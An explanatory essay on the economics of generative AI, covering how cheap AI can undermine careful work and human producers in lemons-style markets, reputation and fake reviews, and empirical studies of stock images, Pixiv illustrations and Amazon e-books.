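Suppose a good day's work is worth $250 to the firm. A careful worker always produces it, at a personal cost in effort that the worker would value at $50. A careless worker's effort costs only $30, and the work turns out well 80% of the time. The firm sees whether the work was good but can't write effort into a contract, and it can't fine anyone for bad work. The most it can do is pay nothing for bad days and a wage of *w* for good ones. The worker chooses to be careful if

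*w* − 50 ≥ 0.8*w* − 30,

so the wage has to be at least $100.

Now AI reduces the cost of careful work from $50 to $40, and the cost of careless work from $30 to $10. Both are easier than before, but carelessness saves the worker $30 instead of $20, so the wage needed to prevent it rises to $150. The firm can also give up on care, pay a flat wage that just keeps the worker from leaving, and accept bad work one day in five. If the worker's best alternative is worth $30 a day, the possibilities are:

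| Per day | Careful job, before AI | Careful job, with AI | Careless job, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $100 | $150 | $40 |
| Firm's profit | $150 | $100 | $160 |
| Worker's wage minus effort | $50 | $110 | $30 |
| Total | $200 | $210 | $190 |
| Bad work | None | None | 20% |

The firm chooses the careless job because that earns it the most profit, even though careful work with AI would create the most total value. The worker loses $20 a day and the firm gains $10.

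If the worker has a better alternative, worth $45 a day, both sides lose. The careless job costs the firm $15 more in wages, which lowers its profit to $145. That is less than the $150 it made before AI but more than the $100 it could make by insisting on care. The firm would prefer that AI had never arrived, but workers can use chatbots without telling anyone. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which workers at over 90% of firms used personal AI tools on the job, while only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions.

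The result assumes that the firm can't observe effort and pay for it directly. If it could, AI would always raise profits. The result also assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for mediocre work by more than the effort needed for excellent work. Fahn and colleagues base this on studies in which AI helped weaker workers most, in writing and customer support among other jobs. A tool that was mainly good at catching mistakes would make careful work easier and could have the opposite effect. And if AI raised the success rate of careless work from 80% to nearly 100%, careless work would lower quality very little.

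Workers with good alternatives are less exposed, because the firm has to pay them well whether or not it wants careful work. In the example, the firm offers the careful job if the worker's alternative is worth more than $20 a day before AI, or more than $90 after. Fahn and colleagues conclude that unemployment benefits and stronger bargaining by workers could help preserve careful jobs. The basic model covers a single job and leaves out promotions and reputations, which give many people a reason to be careful even when nobody is watching.

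Fahn and colleagues haven't tested the model on data, but their predictions could be checked. For workers with poor alternatives to their current job, performance pay should become less common even when their tasks stay the same, and differences in pay and performance within a job should narrow. They also expect the same problem when AI writes a first draft and a person checks it, since an employer can't easily see the effort that goes into checking.

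The model doesn't include the price customers pay, so it can't show whether they end up worse off. If competition forced firms to pass their wage savings on through lower prices, some customers might prefer the cheaper, less reliable product.

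## What happens when buyers cannot tell good work from bad?

Competition keeps quality up only where buyers can judge it. Where they can't, good work may disappear from the market even though buyers would pay what it costs to make. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after the American slang for bad cars, explained how this happens with used cars.

### Used cars

The owner of a used car has driven it and has a fair idea of whether it is good. Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on sale. Owners of good cars would get less than their cars are worth, so they tend to keep them. That lowers the average quality, the price falls, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

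In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale would create value. If the price is 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell, so the average car on sale has quality 0.5, and buyers will pay only 0.75 for it. At a price of 0.75, the average quality drops to 0.375, and buyers will pay only 0.56. At any price, the average car on sale is worth only three quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody buys. If buyers could see quality and had enough money, every car would change hands, for an average gain of 0.5 per car. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

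### Human and AI work at one price

Suppose a piece of human work is worth 10 to any buyer and costs 6 to make, while an AI version is worth 3 and costs 0.5. Human work creates a surplus of 4, and AI work creates 2.5. If buyers could tell them apart and both sold at cost, everyone would choose human work.

If buyers can't tell them apart, the most they will pay is the average value. When a share λ (lambda) of the work on sale is human, that is

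10λ + 3(1 − λ) = 3 + 7λ.

With 80% human work the price can reach 8.6, and with 50% it can reach 6.5. Once the human share λ falls below 3/7, or about 43%, the price no longer covers the human producers' cost of 6, and they leave. They leave sooner if competition keeps the price below 3 + 7λ. Once only AI work remains, the price drops to 0.5 if its sellers compete, and buyers get a surplus of 2.5, compared with the 4 they would have had if they could recognise human work.

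Unlike in the used-car market, the number of lemons isn't fixed. The owner of a bad car has only one to sell, but an AI seller can make another piece of work for 0.5 and sell it for about 6. In a market with 300 human works, the price covers human costs until there are 400 AI works, and the 401st pushes it below those costs. AI sellers have no reason to stop at 400, since each extra piece still earns them about 5.5.

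Unlike the car owners in Akerlof's model, a seller of AI work may not know its quality. Someone who sells AI translations into a language they can't read knows no more than the customer. Akerlof points out that used cars would still sell if owners were as ignorant as buyers, because the owners of good cars wouldn't know to hold them back. The same ignorance wouldn't keep human producers in the market, because they leave when the price is below their costs, and they can see that without knowing how good any particular piece is.

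The loss also depends on how bad the AI work is. If that work were worth 5 to buyers instead of 3, it would create a surplus of 4.5, and buyers and sellers together would gain from the switch. In this example, hidden substitution causes an overall loss only if AI work is worth less than 4.5 to buyers.

People can fail to spot AI work and still judge its quality correctly. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites a field experiment at a UK university in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written exam answers, and a blind test in eight countries in which 97% of listeners couldn't tell AI music from human music. Listeners who hear no difference may have lost nothing. The AI exam answers scored higher than the real students' answers, but an exam is supposed to show what a student has learned, so it matters a great deal that examiners missed them.

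Research on hiring gives some idea of what happens when a market loses a way of judging quality. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where freelancers bid for work. Before AI writing tools spread, an application tailored one standard deviation better raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailored applications fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job.

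Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without informative applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Akerlof's argument predicts this pattern, but the market did not collapse. The hiring rate fell by 1.5% and wages by 5%. Good workers bore most of the loss, while employers came out very slightly ahead because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers.

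Employers had other information to rely on. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of freelancers' cover letters, warns that the harm could be greater in labour markets with fewer credible alternatives to them.

### When checking stops paying

Buyers can often tell good work from bad if they put in the effort. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, asks when the effort is worthwhile. "Human temporal learning" is Cao's term for the knowledge people build up by working on problems over a long time. Checking whether a piece of work reflects that kind of learning pays only if

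*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*,

where *g* is how reliably a check separates the two kinds of work, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), Δ*q* is the difference in value between them, and *c* is the cost of a check. In the example the difference in value is 7, so a perfect check is worth up to 7, and a check with *g* = 0.5 is worth up to 3.5. As AI work comes to look more like human work, *g* falls, and a check that used to pay stops paying. Buyers then pay the average price, and skilled producers leave.

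This rule makes checking look more attractive than it is because it leaves out the share of human work, which Cao includes only in a fuller version in the appendix. In the example, a buyer who checks perfectly and turns down AI work avoids paying 3 + 7λ for something worth 3. AI work makes up a share 1 − λ of purchases, so a check is worth 7λ(1 − λ) on average. This value peaks at 1.75 when half the work is human and falls to 0.63 when the human share is 10% or 90%. Buyers therefore have little reason to check when AI work is rare or when nearly all work is done by AI.

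Cao sorts fields into four stages according to how far checking has broken down, and puts clinical medicine at the safe end. Mistakes there can injure patients, so physicians still review what AI writes. Cao's evidence is recent studies of AI-drafted discharge summaries and emergency-department notes, all of which kept clinicians in the process. Researchers testing a new system have good reason to keep clinicians involved, so these studies provide little evidence about whether physicians review AI drafts on a busy ward.

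In law, penalties give attorneys a reason to check AI's work. Cao cites a 2023 New York ruling that punished attorneys for citing cases an AI had made up, and a Pennsylvania judge's order that attorneys certify their use of AI. Cao asserts that attorneys now check their filings. Many probably do, but the ruling and the order show only that courts care about the problem.

The evidence from academic publishing is much stronger, and Cao thinks volume has overwhelmed reviewers there. Papers reporting simple statistical associations from one US health survey, NHANES, became about 47 times as frequent around the time language models spread. The company behind GPTZero found made-up citations in at least 50 of 300 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, though three to five expert reviewers had read each of them. In software, the maintainer of cURL, an open-source program for transferring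 data, estimated that AI wrote about 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025, and only about 5% of all reports were valid.

The cURL team could recognise a bad report, but checking reports took too much time. The conference reviewers could also have looked up the citations, but Cao gives no figure for how often reviewers missed false citations before AI. The timing of the NHANES surge is consistent with AI being the cause, but timing alone can't prove it.

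The last stage is content platforms, which pay for attention however a video or song was made. Cao relies on the platforms' own policies, such as YouTube's statement that disclosing AI use doesn't limit a video's audience or earnings. This is good evidence that rewards don't depend on whether AI was used, but they may still depend on quality, since viewers can stop watching a bad video. The policies also don't show that skilled creators are leaving. Book sales are a more direct test, and *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that a mass of new AI titles depressed sales in self-published genre fiction.

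Cao doesn't measure detection ability, the quality gap or the cost of checking in any of these fields, and doesn't follow any field from one stage to the next. The ranking is best read as an informed guess about where checking is hardest to sustain. (Cao also argues that better-aligned AI makes the problem worse, because its output has fewer visible mistakes.)

### Reputation, guarantees and brands

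Used-car dealers, publishers and translation agencies that want repeat business have a reason not to cheat. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask when that reason is strong enough to prevent cheating if no court will enforce a promise about quality. They conclude that the seller must earn a profit on good work, because a seller who only breaks even loses nothing by cheating once and closing down.

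Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, works out how high the price has to be. In the formula from Shapiro's 1980 working-paper version, it is the cost of good work plus *r* times the difference in cost between good work and the worst work on the market, where *r* is the interest rate over the time between purchases. In the example, a trusted seller who passes off AI work as human work earns *p* − 0.5 once and then loses every customer. An honest seller earns *p* − 6 on every sale, indefinitely. Honesty pays if

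*p* ≥ 6 + 5.5*r*.

If buyers notice only some of the cheating, Shapiro's formula divides *r* by the share they notice. Buyers have a limit too. They could buy openly labelled AI work at 0.5 and get a surplus of 2.5, so they will pay at most 7.5 for human work. With an interest rate of 10% a year, the prices are:

| How often buyers purchase | Share of cheating they notice | Price that keeps a seller honest | Will buyers pay it? |
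|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | All | 6.04 | Yes |
| Yearly | All | 6.55 | Yes |
| Yearly | Half | 7.10 | Yes |
| Yearly | One in five | 8.75 | No |
| Every five years | All | 9.36 | No |

Reputation works well for things people buy often and can judge afterwards, such as a weekly newsletter, but badly for rare purchases and for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using them. A family that needs one immigration document translated may never hire the translator again and may never find out about a mistake.

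Cheap AI also makes a reputation more expensive to maintain, because sellers save more by cheating. If good work costs 6 and the worst work a seller can get away with costs 3, the price of good work has to exceed its cost by 3*r*. If AI lowers the cost of the worst work to 0.5, the margin has to rise to 5.5*r*.

Newcomers face the greatest difficulty. In Shapiro's model, they have to sell good work at the price of the worst until buyers trust them, so in the example they lose 5.5 on the first sale. An established illustrator may benefit from buyers' distrust, while a beginner can't afford to start. Reputation is also a crude guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers could observe about freelancers, including their ratings on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

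Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know who the seller is, that they tell one another about cheating, and that a cheat can't start again under a new name. But opening a new seller account is easy on many websites. They also assume that a firm that starts cheating won't suddenly produce far more. At an interest rate of 5%, their condition holds as long as cheating raises output by no more than 20 times what the firm would otherwise make. That was a safe assumption about factories in 1981, but it is less safe for an illustrator who secretly switches to an image generator, though finding that many buyers would still take time.

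A seller can also offer a guarantee, which shifts risk away from the buyer. But a simple refund is a weak deterrent when fakes cost almost nothing to make. Suppose a seller charges 6 for AI work sold as human work and refunds anyone who finds out. Cheating remains profitable unless more than 92% of buyers find out and claim. If the fake cost 5 to make, a refund rate of 17% would be enough to remove the profit. A penalty of three times the price would lower the threshold from 92% to 31%, but only if buyers can find and sue the seller. Shapiro adds that guarantees rarely cover everything. For example, a washing machine may have a one-year guarantee when buyers expect it to last for ten.

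Brands and middlemen are probably the best answer when many people buy the same work. Akerlof notes that chain restaurants cluster along highways, where travelers don't know which local restaurants are good. He also says merchants can identify quality and profit from guaranteeing it. A publisher that spends $500 checking a manuscript adds 5 cents to the cost of each copy if it sells 10,000, while a translation agency that spends $500 checking a contract has to charge it all to one client. Cao's threshold is therefore much easier to meet for a popular novel than for a one-off document or a book that sells 20 copies.

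*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that lasting advantage will go to firms that can certify AI output, insure it and pay when it fails. Reputation takes time to work, however. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) shows that sellers who set their quality permanently will choose a lower level than they would if buyers could see it.

### When the reviews are fake too

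Many people learn about a seller from strangers' reviews, and AI can write those as well. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI-written reviews among 13.8 million posted in 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. Trustpilot had verified about 60% of the reviews by linking them to a real transaction. The researchers reasoned that if people were using AI to write fake reviews, the unverified ones should change when OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. They compared reviews from the seven days before and after each such event.

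Unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones. Their average rating fell by 0.017 stars, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for the change, while price cuts had little effect. Lerman and colleagues suspect that businesses were using AI to attack their rivals more than to praise themselves.

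That reading is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody identified any individual review as AI-written, and the reviews didn't become more alike or change in length, as they might have if AI had started writing more of them. Trustpilot also removes about 6% of reviews as fake. It may catch fake praise more easily than fake complaints, which would make the remaining fakes more negative than the full set. But the study can detect only changes right after each event, so it can't show how many AI reviews were already there.

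Fake complaints weaken reputation by punishing honest sellers. In the example with yearly purchases, where buyers notice all cheating, the price that keeps a seller honest is 6.55. If fake reviews also ruin one honest seller in five each year, that price rises to 8.06, because a good name is less worth protecting when it may be lost anyway. Buyers won't pay that much, so human work leaves the market. Fake praise also weakens reputation, by hiding cheating that buyers would otherwise hear about. The measured effects on Trustpilot are far too small to cause either problem by themselves, but they come from models that are now at least about two years old.

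### A laboratory market for AI systems

In Akerlof's model, buyers estimate average quality correctly and adjust what they pay. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave when good and bad AI systems look the same. Its 330 online participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for each correct answer.

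Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants didn't know how many. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was partly misleading because a third of the bad systems also scored high. A final group, in the market with nine bad systems, also saw a second label that identified every bad system. The table's second column combines the groups with and without accuracy labels because the labels made no significant difference to how often people used AI, although they did help people choose better systems.

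| Bad systems out of ten | Decisions handed to AI | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with accuracy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 60% | 1.2 |
| Six | 48% | 0.8 |
| Nine | 33% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Participants delegated less when more of the systems were bad, but they didn't adjust enough. With three bad systems, a randomly chosen system would have been right 67.5% of the time, while people are usually right 50% to 60% of the time on these tasks, yet participants kept 40% of decisions for themselves. With nine bad systems, a random choice was right only 22.5% of the time, yet they still delegated a third of decisions. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of practice barely improved their estimates.

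Full information helped most. When nine systems were bad, participants who saw both labels got about three more answers right in every ten than those who saw only names. But they handed over just 58% of decisions to the systems, even though they could always find one that was right 90% of the time, and so earned almost a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and lingering distrust of AI as reasons.

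The experiment tests only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument, because prices were fixed and there were no real sellers to leave the market. If buyers react as slowly outside the laboratory, prices will fall more slowly than 3 + 7λ as bad work takes over. Good producers will then last longer than the theory predicts, while buyers overpay for bad work. The bad systems were also less accurate than a coin toss, and most cheap AI does better than that. Participants found out after every decision whether the answer was right, which buyers of a credence good never do.

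## What did cheap AI do to markets for images and books?

On one large stock-image site, customers bought more pictures after AI images arrived, and the pictures were about as good as before. Amazon's new e-books got worse on average, yet readers probably benefited slightly overall because so many more books came out. Human photographers and illustrators cut back, while authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT's release increased their output.

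To get results like these, economists have to separate what AI did from everything else that changed in the same months. Their usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a market that AI entered with the change in a similar market that it didn't. Suppose an image site gets 40 new pictures of tennis balls a month before it allows AI images and 60 a month afterwards. Some of that rise might have happened anyway. If a group of pictures closed to AI went from 40 a month to 46 over the same period, the estimated effect of AI is

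(60 − 40) − (46 − 40) = 14 pictures a month.

The two groups can differ in size, but the method assumes they would have changed by similar amounts without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before AI arrived. The method also gives the wrong answer if AI affects the comparison group. If AI led photographers to make three fewer pictures of tennis balls a month and three more of Starbucks cups, the method would give a loss of six tennis ball pictures instead of three.

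### A site that let AI into some markets

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a leading stock-image platform, which it doesn't name. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but for legal reasons it kept AI out of news pictures and pictures of real brands. Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a market and collected data on 1,841 keywords, with about 3.3 million images. The 395 brand keywords, such as Chanel, stayed closed to AI, which made them an unusually good comparison group for the others, which opened about six months after the announcement.

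Before AI, 82% of new images in the brand markets sold, compared with 24% in the open markets, but output and sales had followed similar trends in both. Spillovers should be smallest in the brand markets whose pictures looked least like those in the open markets, and the results also held up when Goldberg and Lam gave those brand markets more weight.

The table shows the estimated changes once AI images were on sale. The first column has figures from the paper's introduction, and the second has percentages worked out from its regression results. The third comes from the abstract of Goldberg's May 2026 talk at Northwestern University, listed on the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* page (2026).

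| Change caused by admitting AI | 2025 introduction | 2025 regressions | May 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Sellers not using AI | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| New images | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | – | −20% | −15% |
| Images sold | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold, made without AI | – | −32% | −28% |
| Variety | +28% to 35% | +6% | – |
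| Quality of new images | +2% | +1% | +10% |

Some of the differences between the first two columns come from conversion errors. The regressions use logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.786 means a rise of 119%, but the figure in the introduction is 78%. The variety figures may differ because they are based on different measures.

The size of the sales gain is uncertain. Goldberg and Lam knew whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed every sale happened in the month of publication. When they instead spread sales over later months, following the pattern in a smaller sample, the gain shrank from 48% to 13%, but the fall in sales of human-made images remained about a third.

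Human sellers began leaving before they faced any competition from AI images. In the six months after the announcement, the number of active sellers fell by 14% and the number of new images by 11%. The images that remained scored slightly higher on quality, which suggests that weaker sellers left first.

### Why the platform's rules matter

Buyers on this platform could see which images were AI-made and could filter them out. The platform ran its own detection tools and suspended sellers it caught lying about their images. Sellers also had little to gain by lying, because AI images sold for the same price as photographs. Goldberg and Lam therefore had reliable labels, but their results are weak evidence about a site where AI images pass as photographs.

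Customers paid a monthly subscription for a set number of images, all at the same price. The seller received 33% of the net price, or about $1 per image on a $30 plan for ten images. The price didn't change when AI arrived, so buyers got none of the cost savings and could gain only from a better choice of images. Higher sales are reasonable evidence that they did gain, but not proof, because subscribers with unused allowance could take extra images without paying more.

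Fixed prices also prevent the downward spiral of a lemons market. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied China's leading platform for commissioning artwork, where prices could change. After an advanced image generator leaked, prices there fell, but orders grew enough to raise total revenue.

The stock-image platform also reviewed every submission, partly by hand, for technical quality, originality and repetition, so many of the worst AI images presumably never reached a buyer. But review gets harder as volume grows. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reported that Adobe Stock held 313 million AI images and 342 million others, and that Adobe had allegedly restricted uploads in response.

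### What "quality" means for a stock image

The quality scores in the 2025 paper are predicted sales. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before AI to predict from an image's content whether it would sell. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, the model scores the one that sold higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score therefore means that an image resembles what people used to buy. Images that buyers wouldn't want might still score well, such as a businessman with six fingers, or a smiling team around a laptop when thousands of similar pictures already exist.

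On that measure, new images improved by about 1%, and the images people bought improved slightly less. Changes that small are best treated as no loss in quality. This suggests that much of the switch happened because AI could do the work, at least for the ordinary commercial images that buyers wanted. The 10% gain in the 2026 update is based on measures described as novel in its abstract, so it may not be comparable with the 1% figure.

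In the 2025 version of their paper, Goldberg and Lam found that AI images differed from those already on the site and widened the range of images. The abstract of the 2026 version adds that AI images crowd together, which may limit their value, and that people working without AI have moved into niches.

Buyers who want human-made pictures have lost some choice. Goldberg and Lam measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. Among sellers not using AI, the index rose by about 540 from an average of 1,400. That increase would take a typical market past 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market under US merger guidelines.

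Sales rose by 63% in markets of below-median size and by 35% in the rest. Small markets probably gained more because photographing an obscure subject had never been worth the expense. Goldberg and Lam estimate that human output fell by 13% in the smaller markets and 25% in the larger ones, even though they warn in their abstract that niche markets are particularly at risk of losing human work.

### Illustrators and photographers cut back

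Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site where people share art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. On 3 October 2022 the company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was very good at that style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics were AI-made. The generator was less useful for comics because it couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. The paper therefore uses comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

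Illustrators already on the site before the launch uploaded about 10% fewer posts over the following six months than they otherwise would have. The drop was 14% for those who linked to sites where they sold their work and 9% for the rest. The most productive 1% cut back disproportionately. Comic artists, the comparison group, also faced some AI competition, so the true effect on illustrators may be larger.

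Fewer than 0.5% of existing creators switched to posting mostly AI work. Nearly all the AI pictures came from newcomers, who posted about 15 illustrations a month, compared with an average of 1.6 for existing illustrators.

Lost attention explains part of the decline. Illustrations received fewer bookmarks after the launch, and bookmarks turn followers into paying subscribers. Uploads and bookmarks also fell more in franchises, such as Pokémon, that attracted more AI pictures. Anger at AI alone wouldn't explain why the decline followed the competition so closely. The illustrators most exposed to AI competition also began to avoid the tags that AI pictures used most and to draw from more franchises.

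On Pixiv, where viewers don't pay to look at pictures, AI pictures by established users got about 63 bookmarks a month while they were new, compared with 75 for human ones. The gap is modest given how much less effort AI pictures take. Kim and colleagues didn't estimate whether viewers were better or worse off.

Kim and colleagues also avoid a statistical problem in Goldberg and Lam's stock-image study by using Poisson regression, which can handle zeros directly. Many artists post nothing in a given month, and zero has no logarithm, so Goldberg and Lam add one before taking logs. Percentages calculated that way change with the units, so counting images in dozens instead of singly would give a different answer. The directions of change in the stock-image study are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

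Some creators react to AI before it competes with them. In summer 2020 Unsplash, a stock-photo platform, released 25,000 images for companies to use in developing AI. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, photographers whose pictures were in the release then uploaded about 40% fewer new images than comparable photographers, and were more likely to leave the platform. Good image generators didn't exist yet, so lost sales to AI can't explain the drop. The researchers didn't ask the photographers why they left. Kim and colleagues think studies of popular, productive creators, including this one, overstate the effect on creators in general.

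The Unsplash result also suggests that the sellers who left the stock-image platform before AI images went on sale there may have been objecting to AI rather than losing customers to it. Buyers lose the pictures either way, but better pay for training data would be more likely to bring back sellers who left in protest than those who left because they lost customers.

### Three times as many e-books

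Reimers and Waldfogel's research on Amazon e-books has changed a good deal since they first published it in January 2026. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), has "Usage" in its title where earlier versions had "Quality". "Usage" fits better because their main measure is the number of reader ratings.

The May revision, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), gives the fullest account of the method. The number of new titles stayed at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Travel books grew most, with about nine times as many new titles in the peak month of 2025 as in that of 2022. Reimers and Waldfogel ran an AI text detector on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 randomly chosen titles. It found AI text in 30% of new titles in 2023, 45% in 2024 and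 more than 60% during 2025.

AI titles received about 61% fewer ratings than human-written ones in the same category and month, and their average score was 0.2 stars lower. Average quality fell because the number of AI titles grew, while human-written books stayed about the same in number and appeal. In May, Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement among the best 200 new titles in each category and month. Their earlier results covered the top 100.

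Much of the gap between AI and human books comes from who uses AI. Authors whose first book appeared after 2022 used it in more than 40% of their books, while returning authors used it in about 10%. Among returning authors, those whose earlier books had sold poorly used it most. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only 35% to 40% of the gap remained. In 2023, an author's AI book received about 35% fewer ratings than the same author's other books, and that difference had shrunk by 2025.

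The estimated benefit to readers has fallen since the first version. In January Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise the consumer surplus from books by "a quarter to a half". In May they estimated that AI titles had raised it by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. In the latest abstract they write only that surplus rose "modestly". The January figure was for the long run and the May figures are for single years of releases, so they don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the later versions don't support a gain of a quarter.

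The model guarantees that the gain is positive. In its simplest form, a reader's surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + e^δ₁ + e^δ₂ + …),

where each δ (delta) is the appeal of one book, inferred from how many people used it. Every term is above zero, so adding a book can never lower the total, however bad the book is. Reimers and Waldfogel compared all new titles with the human-written ones alone, so their data determine only the size of the gain. The May figure for 2025 ranges from 3% to 10%, depending on how interchangeable readers find different books.

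The model leaves out the time readers spend looking through titles they don't want. A search cost like the one in Zhang and Zhang's model could cancel a gain of this size. The calculation also assumes that people would have written the same books without AI. This assumption is easier to accept for books than for images, because authors who were active before ChatGPT have kept their non-AI output steady while releasing additional books that contain AI text.

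### Dilution

Producers can earn less even when no one leaves the market and no one is deceived. Suppose 100 novels share $10,000 of sales, an average of $100 each. If 100 more novels arrive and total sales rise to $12,000, the average falls to $60. Readers may be happier with the wider choice, but authors earn 40% less per book on average. Dilution is this fall in sales and attention per work, which happens when new works arrive faster than demand grows. It would happen even if the new novels were as good as the old ones.

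In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for dilution in self-published genre fiction, such as romance, crime and fantasy. They matched a random sample of 14,419 e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026 to daily Amazon sales. They ran an AI detector over the full text of each book to catch AI use that a preview would miss, and called a book substantially AI-written if the detector flagged more than 25% of its text.

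| | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average AI-written book sold poorly, but some sold very well. One sold about 80,000 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut. Substantially AI-written books grew from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about a fifth by spring 2026. They also made up 31% of new arrivals in the top 25 of their genres.

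Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Taken alone, these numbers exaggerate the decline in revenue per title, because the sample contains no books from before 2023 and so starts almost empty. If authors released the same number of books every quarter without AI, and each book earned $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one, then by the 13th quarter there would be 13 times as many books on sale but only 3.4 times as much revenue. Revenue per book would have dropped by about 74% because most of the books would be old.

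Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing books at the same age. They count each book's revenue from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale, and compare 2023 releases with 2025 releases. Revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the drop isn't only due to weak AI titles pulling down the average.

That is good evidence of a decline but weaker evidence that AI caused it. AI could enter every genre, so there is no comparison group like the one on the stock-image platform. The data also begin after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether revenue per book was already falling. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational for similar reasons.

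The best clue that AI books diluted the market comes from the exception, the group that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI reached this group latest and least, and its revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. Human authors also lost more ground where more books were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, whose readers all draw on the same pool. Dilution would produce both results, though readers may simply have wanted more fantasy in 2025.

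Reimers and Waldfogel found no such decline. In their data, which cover every kind of e-book, human-written titles attracted about as many ratings as before. Both findings could be true if the damage is concentrated in genre fiction, where readers switch easily between similar books. Or prices may have fallen while readership held up, which would reduce revenue but not ratings. Authors who earn less per book may also respond by writing more, which would fit the rise in releases by established authors.

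In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about training AI on books, the judge suggested that market dilution could determine whether such training is lawful, but found no evidence of dilution in that case. A court can find substantial harm to authors even in a market where readers gained.

### Does the lemons account fit?

Akerlof's argument makes several predictions that can be checked against these markets.

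| Market | Could buyers see what was AI? | Average quality | Human producers | Sales or supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemons model | No | Falls | The good ones leave | Trade shrinks |
| Stock images | Yes | Slightly up | Fewer, with the weakest leaving | Sales up |
| Pixiv illustrations | Yes | Not measured | Post less, especially the most productive | Many more AI pictures |
| All Amazon e-books | No | Down | Established authors publish more | Releases tripled |
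| Self-published genre fiction | No | Not measured directly | Earn less per book | Revenue up |

None of the four markets fits the lemons prediction. The stock-image platform showed almost the opposite, which is unsurprising given its labels and fixed prices. Goldberg and Lam's model allows for a lemons outcome, in which AI images are so much worse than human ones that buyers stop searching and the market contracts. Sales rose on the platform they studied, which rules out that outcome there.

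Pixiv resembles a lemons market in that the most productive and commercial artists cut back the most. But Pixiv asks users to flag AI pictures and shows the flag to viewers, so deception can't be the main reason artists cut back. They lost attention to pictures that viewers could see were AI-made, which is ordinary competition, and viewers may have been content with it.

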